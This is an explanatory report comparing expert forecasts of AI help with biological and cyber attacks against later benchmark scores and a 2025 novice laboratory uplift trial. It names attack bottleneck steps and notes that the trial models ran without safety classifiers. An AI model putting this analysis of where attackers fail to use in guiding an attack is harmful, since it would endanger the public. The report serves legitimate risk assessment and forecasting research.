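# How expert judgments about AI-assisted attacks compare with later trials, benchmarks and incidents

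## What is being checked, and how a judgment is scored

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies want to know how much AI systems could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Past attacks provide little evidence, because bioterrorism has been very rare and the catastrophes that worry risk assessors most have never happened. Assessors therefore ask virologists, biosecurity specialists, security engineers and sometimes professional forecasters which parts of an attack are hardest, how much AI would help with each, and how much more likely it would make an attack. Much of what policymakers believe about AI and weapons rests on the answers. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, both call for assessments of such risks, but, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, they largely leave the method undefined.

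An elicited judgment is an estimate, usually a number or a range, obtained by questioning experts in a structured way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask each expert for a most likely value and a range around it. They follow the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer alone, discuss one another's answers and answer again, and the organizers combine the final estimates. Few people know both AI and a weapons field well, so organizers also turn to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and simulated experts with language models in the others.

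### Steps, tests and trials

Most elicitations break an attack into steps. To get the chance of end-to-end success, which means completing every required step, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the chances of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of passing each step, so help can raise it most at the steps attackers are least likely to pass. Suppose attackers pass one step 90% of the time and another 5% of the time. Help that raises the first rate to 99% increases the chance of completing the attack by a tenth, while help that raises the second to 50% increases it tenfold. The second is a bottleneck step, meaning one that stops most people who attempt it.

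Errors in the step estimates multiply too. If an expert gives each of five steps a 60% chance when the true chance is 40%, the overall estimate is 7.8% instead of 1.0%, almost eight times too high. Step-by-step questioning can therefore produce a poor overall estimate from a panel whose individual answers look reasonable.

Assessors define bottlenecks differently. Murray and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that counted any step taking at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck. A step can take many resources and still rarely fail, so a panel using this definition and a panel looking for steps that often fail could name different bottlenecks for the same attack without disagreeing about any fact. In biology, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three "hard steps" for a lone attacker: finding a virus that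 would spread, getting materials without detection, and doing the laboratory work. The laboratory work draws on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in words. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single step blocks every attempt, and that removing one barrier matters more when the others are already weak.

Researchers measure how much AI helps mainly with benchmarks and uplift trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models. The questions in a troubleshooting benchmark are about why a laboratory procedure went wrong and how to fix it, so they come closer to testing tacit knowledge than textbook questions do. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone, expressed as a difference or a ratio of success rates. Uplift trials measure it by randomly assigning people to a group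 that may use AI or one that may not (a randomized controlled trial, or RCT). RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for example, reports a trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

The word "uplift" can mean different things in older documents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organizations define it in contradictory ways. OpenAI, for instance, has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants.

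### Four quantities that people confuse

A forecast about AI and attacks can be about how well a model scores alone, how well a person does with the model, how often people attempt attacks and succeed, or how much harm follows. These quantities are only loosely related.

A model's score can differ from the performance of the person using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices had access to several language models for up to 13 hours on the longest written and coding tasks. AI helped them a great deal, yet the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A model that scores well on written tests may also give little help with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant uplift in a real laboratory from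 models that did well on biology benchmarks. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory studies.

Estimating the frequency of attacks from a person's performance requires several more assumptions. Righetti assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to about 11%, and that it also helps with planning. In his model, this elevenfold rise in ability increases the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. To calculate this, Righetti had to estimate how many capable people would try in a given year (fewer than one in a million), how many of them the authorities would stop, and how often a release would start an epidemic. No uplift trial measures any of these.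 Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model arrived at a similar median, 0.1% rising to 0.6%, but their estimates are also judgments.

Other forecasters see an even weaker link between trial results and real-world risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a panel to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, against 5% without it. Given that fivefold uplift, the panel's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

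Harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success, and nobody measures it precisely, even where attacks are common. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. A forecast of $500 billion in "cyber losses" would match the first estimate but be about thirty times the FBI's figure.

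Company safety thresholds also measure different quantities. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to added expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. An expert's prediction of when models will "reach the danger threshold" means different things for different companies.

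A forecast can be tested only against results for the quantity it is about. If an expert predicted more attacks, neither a record benchmark score nor a trial that finds no uplift shows whether the prediction was right. Either result can still strengthen or weaken the reasoning behind the forecast, if the expert stated that reasoning beforehand.

### How to score a forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that 10% of novices in a trial will complete a task with the internet alone and 20% with AI. The trial finds 5% and 10%.

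| | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with internet alone | 10% | 5% | 5 points too high |
| Success with AI | 20% | 10% | 10 points too high |
| Uplift as a difference | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points too high |
| Uplift as a ratio | 2 | 2 | none |

The forecaster got both success rates wrong but the ratio between them exactly right. A rival who predicted 5% in both groups would be closer on the rates, exactly right for one group and 5 points too low for the other, but would miss the effect of AI altogether. The rival's forecast is more useful for estimating how many people could do the task, while the first is more useful to someone who already has a good estimate of unaided success and wants to know what AI adds.

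The trial result is itself uncertain. With 100 people in each group, 5 successes in one and 10 in the other are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.7 to about 5.6, so a trial of that size could not confidently distinguish the first forecaster's prediction from the rival's. A forecast can therefore miss the reported figure and still be right about the underlying effect.

When a forecast names a date, its error is the number of years between that date and the event. In 2026, a forecast for 2030 or later can be scored only if the event has already happened, so every such forecast scored so far put the event too late. Forecasts for those years that will prove correct can't be scored yet, which skews any early tally.

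The Brier score is the usual measure for a forecast that gives the probability of a single event. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. One event reveals little about the forecaster, and a forecast of 50% reveals nothing, because it scores 0.25 whatever happens. Righetti recalls a 2005 survey, led by US Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%.

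A scoring rule for ranges should reward both accuracy and precision, since a range of 0% to 100% can never miss. One common rule for a 90% range adds its width to twenty times the distance by which the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If the result is 10%, a range of 5% to 40% scores 35, a range of 5% to 15% scores 10, and a range of 15% to 30% scores 115 because it misses by 5 points. Parry and colleagues used a related rule, the S-score, to rank their panel on 12 questions with known answers. Organizers of an elicitation can also use these scores for performance weighting, which gives more influence to experts who did better on questions with known answers.

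### Why few judgments ever meet a result

Many judgments are worded too vaguely to check. Murray and colleagues observe that a prediction that AI will raise damage "significantly" is much harder to disprove than a prediction of a tenfold increase. Official documents have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues single out "meaningful uplift" as a phrase that identifies the right concern but gives no enforceable number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise criticizes a company framework for relying on "material uplift" without saying how much is material.

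Even a clearly worded judgment may be hard to test if the event is rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Ten years without an attack are 97% likely if the first is right and 86% likely if the second is, so a decade without one is only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The absence of attacks does limit how high a believable estimate can be, as Murray and colleagues note for biological weapons, but it does little to distinguish between low ones. Cyberattacks are frequent, but incident databases typically don't record whether AI was involved. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI spreads into ordinary work, attacks carried out without it, which are the baseline for any uplift estimate, will become hard to find.

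Some results that could be used to check forecasts exist but are kept secret. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials. They did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for proprietary or security reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, advises companies to withhold sensitive details from the public and give them to an independent body. That is sensible for security, but it means outside forecasters can't learn how accurate they were.

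AI models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Anthropic released a new model halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and they added it to the set on offer. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a publicly available model that began to refuse requests it had earlier accepted, though its name had not changed. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but an uplift trial needs new participants each time. By the time a result appears, a forecaster whose prediction it contradicts can fairly reply that the forecast was about AI in general and the trial was about last year's models. Researchers also recruit students and professionals instead of attackers, and a trial covers only the route to an attack that its designers chose, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

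Finally, many judgments are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event assuming that some other event has happened. If the assumed event never happens, the forecast earns no score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, among them matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The fivefold increase does not measure the effect of those abilities alone, because AI would probably have advanced in other ways too by the time models had them. Even if models gain the abilities, only an epidemic or a very long wait would make it possible to score the 1.5%. The troubleshooting test can, however, check the same experts' forecast of when models would match the virologists.

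## The virology troubleshooting test that experts expected AI to master after 2030

The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% come from a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops methods for getting better forecasts from experts and generalists. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary released with the study in July 2025, the institute described it as the largest study yet of expert views on whether language models could help people make biological weapons. The institute recruited faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of these groups, only the workshop attendees were clearly selected for an interest in AI. Of the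 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The superforecasters qualified through strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

Everyone first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under thirteen assumptions about what AI models would be able to do if tested in the first quarter of 2026. The 1.5% figure assumes that AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Some other assumptions raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance of such an epidemic in a decade, and 1.5% would mean about a 14% chance.

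The institute also asked about scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in the 50% case. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Surprisingly, 1.25% is lower than the 1.5% estimate for the test score. The danger would be plain if half of all non-experts could make a live virus, whereas a test score is only indirect evidence that AI might give people that ability. The gap is small and may be noise, or panel members may have been judging AI progress in general instead of each ability on its own.

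Most experts on the panel thought models would reach the various levels between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected a model to match the best team of virologists only after 2030.

### How the test works

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the VCT to measure the kind of help a researcher gets from an experienced colleague. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. The virologists SecureBio recruited averaged just under six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing the other's identity, and SecureBio threw out any question a non-expert could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what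 to do next. The questions cover virology methods that could serve either beneficial or harmful research, but SecureBio left out some material it judged too hazardous.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes SecureBio's preferred settings for the test, under which each question has four to ten statements and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, assuming at least one statement is true.

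To set a human baseline, SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions on the methods they considered among their strongest. They averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet, as *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

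The scoring rule exaggerates this margin by turning small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 78% of the time and makes errors independently. The virologist would get all the statements right on about 23% of six-statement questions (0.78⁶). Someone with 87% accuracy per statement would do so on about 43%. In this simplified example, an improvement of nine percentage points on individual statements almost doubles the score.

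### How late the forecast was

Meeting the institute's threshold was harder than beating a typical virologist. The institute and SecureBio compared o3 with five teams of virologists and set the threshold at the best team's performance. A team probably scores well above its average member, because the answer key reflects what several virologists agreed on, and people who compare notes tend to converge on such answers. Using the best of five teams raises the threshold further.

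o3 reached that level in April 2025. The institute says that models reached some of its thresholds in the months after the survey, so panel members waited less than a year for something they had expected to take about six. A forecast of "after 2030" means January 2031 at the earliest, so the median forecast was at least five and a half years too late. The error is larger if the median respondent had a date well beyond 2030 in mind.

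The institute thinks a second threshold, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats, has probably been met too. This is weaker evidence because the institute is not certain and "strong" is open to dispute. Even if two of the thirteen scenarios came true earlier than forecast, that does not show that the panel's forecasts for the other eleven were too late.

Part of the panel's error was underestimating models that already existed. SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before o3. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, better than about three quarters of the virologists. No published result shows a model matching the best team before o3, but by early 2025 models were already ahead of most individual virologists on this test.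 A forecaster who knew that would probably not have expected models to need until after 2030 to match the best team.

### Why the forecasters were late

Panel members could not have known this from published scores. SecureBio's results include o3, so they came out after the survey, and the institute ran the team comparison only after the risk forecasts were in. To name a date, panel members had to guess how well current models did on the test, how fast models were improving, and how well the best of five teams would do. SecureBio's own researchers would have guessed badly, because they had not expected models to be ahead of experts already and had expected individual virologists to be better at finding the answer that experts as a group agreed on.

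Evidence about the pace of progress was easier to find. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, compiled scores on public biology benchmarks. Models were mostly below expert level in early 2023 and had clearly passed it on most of these tests by mid-2025. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. The panel could not have seen the VCT figures, but scores on the older benchmarks had been rising for two years, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have struggled to justify a date after 2030.

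Some panel members may have expected the VCT to be harder for AI than other benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge. SecureBio designed it to capture what researchers learn in laboratory meetings and hallway conversations and seldom find in textbooks, and many scientists doubt that a model trained mostly on text could pick that up. That expectation was partly right. By June 2025, the VCT was the only one of the three public benchmarks AI companies used most often to assess biological risk that Ho and Berg did not consider largely saturated. But it stayed difficult for models for months rather than years. SecureBio's explanation is that much supposedly tacit knowledge is written down, scattered across papers, online forums and patents, and that models have combined fragments no single scientist would ever read together.

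Doubts about tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters, most of whom had presumably never worked in a laboratory, also expected the change to take until about 2030. They may have deferred to the usual scientific view, but it seems at least as likely that both groups did not know how good the models were. SecureBio surveyed some of the virologists after they had taken the VCT. Almost all expected that a model matching their performance would make them much more productive, but all of them said they did not currently use language models in their work. They were not the same people as the institute's panel, but they had similar professional backgrounds. If the panelists didn't use the models either, they were poorly placed to judge what the models could do.

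The low human scores also contributed. People probably expect a team of top virologists to get most of a virology test right, and a model has to improve much more to reach 80% than to reach 40%. SecureBio interprets its results as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd". Each answer key records a consensus among a few virologists, individual experts often depart from that consensus, and models are good at reproducing it because their training data contain so much expert writing. If that is right, a model can beat most experts on the VCT without understanding virology better than any of them. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it has begun to consider how to measure progress where expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

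SecureBio now runs a public dashboard with all its results, covering more than three years of models from nine companies. Future panels will be able to consult these scores.

### Does a written test measure the right thing?

Virologists who doubt the importance of these results usually point out that answering questions is not laboratory work. Ho and Berg take this objection seriously, noting that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire only by doing. Such tests also don't show whether someone could get access to a well-equipped laboratory. In their view, a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. A SecureBio researcher adds in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that a test of this kind covers only single-turn conversations, whereas a person stuck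 on an experiment would go back and forth with the model for days.

SecureBio concedes that the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, because the test covers only standard techniques that researchers use daily for good purposes. It also concedes that a novice may not know enough to ask the test's detailed questions. But SecureBio argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a novice get far enough to run into such problems, and the VCT covers the ones that virologists think people are most likely to fail to solve without experienced help.

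Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than the other common benchmarks, partly because it was built around practical knowledge. They also think sceptics may overrate physical skill, which virologists don't seem to consider much more important than other obstacles. They remain reluctant to infer uplift from any question-and-answer test. Parry and colleagues asked a panel to forecast the results of a laboratory trial, and AI helped novices less than the panel expected, which seems to justify that caution.

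None of this makes the forecast dates more accurate, because the panel was forecasting performance on the test. The institute asked when a model would match the best of five teams on the VCT, and a model did so within months. Someone who thought a model could pass the test without any laboratory skill had a reason to name an earlier date than the rest of the panel.

The objection does bear on the 1.5% estimate, which depends on what a high score implies in practice. Experts who saw the VCT as a stand-in for real laboratory ability may have assumed that a model matching top virologists on the test could also guide a novice through the work. The result suggests that a model can do the first without being able to do the second. In a TIME article reposted by WISH Pittsburgh, the institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, maintained that AI capabilities expected in the near term could still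 meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic. He may be right, since a panel that misjudges how soon an ability will arrive can still judge its consequences well. So far, though, only the survey's dates could be checked.

### Scores in 2026 and other troubleshooting tests

Models have moved further ahead of experts on the VCT since o3. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. OpenAI's next flagship scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In the newest result, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61%. SecureBio now gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on VCT-v2, a revised version that is harder to pass through shortcuts,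 so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its high score.

Progress has not been uniform. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but worse on its tests of molecular biology methods and of highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability.

Recent scores are also harder to compare because models now refuse some of the questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the VCT, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct, which it uses as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give about 60% if refusals scored zero in the 55.8% figure. These differences are almost as large as the gains from one model to the next, so a forecast that a model would reach 60% by a certain date could be right or wrong depending on the scoring method.

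OpenAI uses the VCT and three other tests to judge whether a model could help novices with the laboratory side of making known biological threats. For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, it took 108 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark by the research organization FutureHouse and removed the answer options. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious error and the failed result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions on 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own practice and that are not available online. The fourth test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

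| Test | OpenAI's expert benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

The expert figures are roughly the 80th percentile of the experts who took each test, except on the tacit knowledge questions, where OpenAI uses the most common expert answer. The model exceeds the expert figure on those questions only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to safety training, which makes the model refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

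GPT-6 Astra scores well above experts on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, but still below them on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which uses published ones. One would expect the opposite if tacit knowledge were the main obstacle for AI. Most of this contrast comes from the expert figures, which differ by almost 18 points between the two tests, while the model's scores differ by 7. The expert figures also come from small groups, 12 scientists for TroubleshootingBench and 19 for ProtocolQA Open-Ended. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the top two or three, so a different group might have changed it considerably.

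A test's format affects how closely models match experts. By mid-2025, DeepSeek-R1 had scored 76.9% on the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, close to the 79.0% for human experts, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). More than a year later, a far stronger model still scored below OpenAI's expert figure on questions from the same set because it had to write its own answers. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find errors in biological procedures, two models had passed the expert score of 38.4% by mid-2025, including o4-mini at 45.1%.

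An expert who predicted in early 2025 that AI would match scientists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures by the end of 2026 would therefore be right on BioLP-Bench, TroubleshootingBench and the VCT, but apparently wrong on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this ambiguity by naming the test and the human team that a model had to match. This made the panel's error easy to see, but the error concerns only one test. If the institute had picked ProtocolQA Open-Ended and OpenAI's expert figure, a forecast of "after 2030" could still turn out to be right.

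### Which biology tests still tell models apart

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates one model from another. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that most public multiple-choice biology benchmarks were saturated. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and its tacit knowledge questions for the same reason, although GPT-6 Astra still misses many of the questions on both. Ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key can limit scores to well below 100%.

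Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, looked at saturation question by question using item response theory. This is a statistical method, common in educational testing, that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In one standard version, the chance of a correct answer is

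P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Take two models with abilities of 4 and 5 and a question with a difficulty of 0, with a set to 1. The models answer correctly 98% and 99% of the time, so the question hardly distinguishes them. On a question with a difficulty of 4.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. An average over thousands of easy questions and a few hard ones can hide that difference almost completely.

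Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a set of harder tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in those harder tasks, which researchers also believe are the most relevant to real-world risk. The flattening scores on older benchmarks therefore do not mean that models have stopped improving at biology. The link between the harder tasks and what an attacker could do is still a theory, and testing it would require people to work with the models in a laboratory.

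## The 2025 laboratory trial in which AI helped novices less than forecast

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, now Active Site, tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the main hands-on tasks involved in making a virus. About half could use the best AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them. The forecasts were therefore about the same quantity the trial measured, which is rare for expert judgments about AI and biological weapons.

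### How the trial worked

For the trial, Hong and colleagues recruited adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so many had some textbook knowledge. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The groups worked in separate spaces, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

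The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the help available to someone who had already bypassed those safeguards.

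Three of the trial's five tasks counted toward the main result: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in cells. The virus was harmless and could not replicate on its own. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a procedure, work out what supplies it required, and pick them from a list that also contained irrelevant items. Participants could attempt each task as often as time allowed.

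Participants necessarily knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before passing them on. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began. After it ended, they lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of one material. They did not yet know which group any sample came from, so they could not have used the change to favor either side.

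Completing the three tasks falls well short of succeeding at every step of a real attack. Participants did the tasks separately in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find a laboratory and supplies and make each step work with the one before. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, adds that the virus in the trial is simpler to build than influenza.

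### The result

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Uplift, the ratio of the two success rates, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 76% of the time. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. The ratio was 0.80 among the 128 who attended nearly every session, so dropouts do not explain the result.

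So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. To get a steadier estimate, the team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model uses each participant's performance on one task to help estimate their general skill, and the effect of AI on one task to help estimate its effect on the others. The estimated ratio for the three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. This ratio is higher than 0.79 because the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. It is also more precise, but the team chose the model only after seeing how few people had finished, whereas it had committed to the simple count in advance.

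### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each respondent predicted what percentage of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts and the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The differences and ratios are calculated from the medians, so they may not match any one person's forecast.

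| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial team's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected AI to help and overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without it. The trial team had been more optimistic than the median respondent. Hong and colleagues admit the work was considerably harder for novices than their pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested.

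A modest error on each task is enough to put the combined forecast this far off. If the three tasks are independent, a 65% chance of success on each gives a 27% chance of completing all three, and a 40% chance on each gives 6%.

Forecasters in other fields make a similar error. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts for 100 social science projects and found that people overestimate the effects of experimental treatments on average, although the average forecast is still a good guide to the actual effect. Benchmark scores probably encouraged the error here. By the time Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, o3 was outscoring almost all virologists on the VCT, so anyone who knew this had some reason to expect the model to be useful in a laboratory.

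### What the trial ruled out

The trial refutes all three forecasts of how well novices would do with AI. Only four of the 77 novices with AI completed the tasks. If the true success rate were 27%, about 21 would have been expected to succeed, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would be about one in a million. The superforecasters' 16% would mean about 12 successes, with about a 0.4% chance of four or fewer. The virologists' 40% would mean about 31.

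The forecasts for the internet group fit the results better. If the median forecast of 12% were right, about nine of the 76 people would be expected to succeed, and five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time, which is too often to reject the forecast. The superforecasters' 8% is closer to the result. Only the virologists' 30%, which would mean about 23 successes, is clearly wrong.

Whether the forecasts of uplift are consistent with the trial depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference in success rates or as a ratio. For the difference, the trial's 95% interval runs from 9.9 points in favor of the internet group to 6.9 points in favor of the AI group. The median forecast of a 15-point gain lies far outside that interval, and the superforecasters' 8 points fall just outside. For the ratio, the median forecast of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and just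 inside the pooled model's interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose the true success rates were 4% without AI and 9% with it, a ratio of 2.25. The most likely outcome would be about three successes without AI and seven with it. The trial's result of five and four would be unlikely, but not unlikely enough for a trial of this size to exclude those rates.

So the panel was wrong about how many novices could do the work with AI, but may still have been right that AI roughly doubles the number. The trial mainly shows that the multiplier was below about 2.6 for these models and novices. That rules out the fivefold uplift in Parry and colleagues' hypothetical trial. The elevenfold rise in Righetti's model of lone attackers is much further outside the interval, although he was considering science graduates and a virus as complex as influenza.

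The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but they expected AI to multiply success rates by 1.3, almost exactly the pooled model's estimate. They seem to have greatly overestimated what beginners could do, and to have misjudged the effect of AI much less. They may have forgotten how hard the work was before they learned it. The superforecasters came closest on the success rates but expected AI to double them.

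### Which forecasters were most accurate

Parry and colleagues looked at the 15 respondents with the best S-scores, the top fifth. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If every respondent had been equally likely to make the top 15, the chance of it including no virologists would have been about 1.5%.

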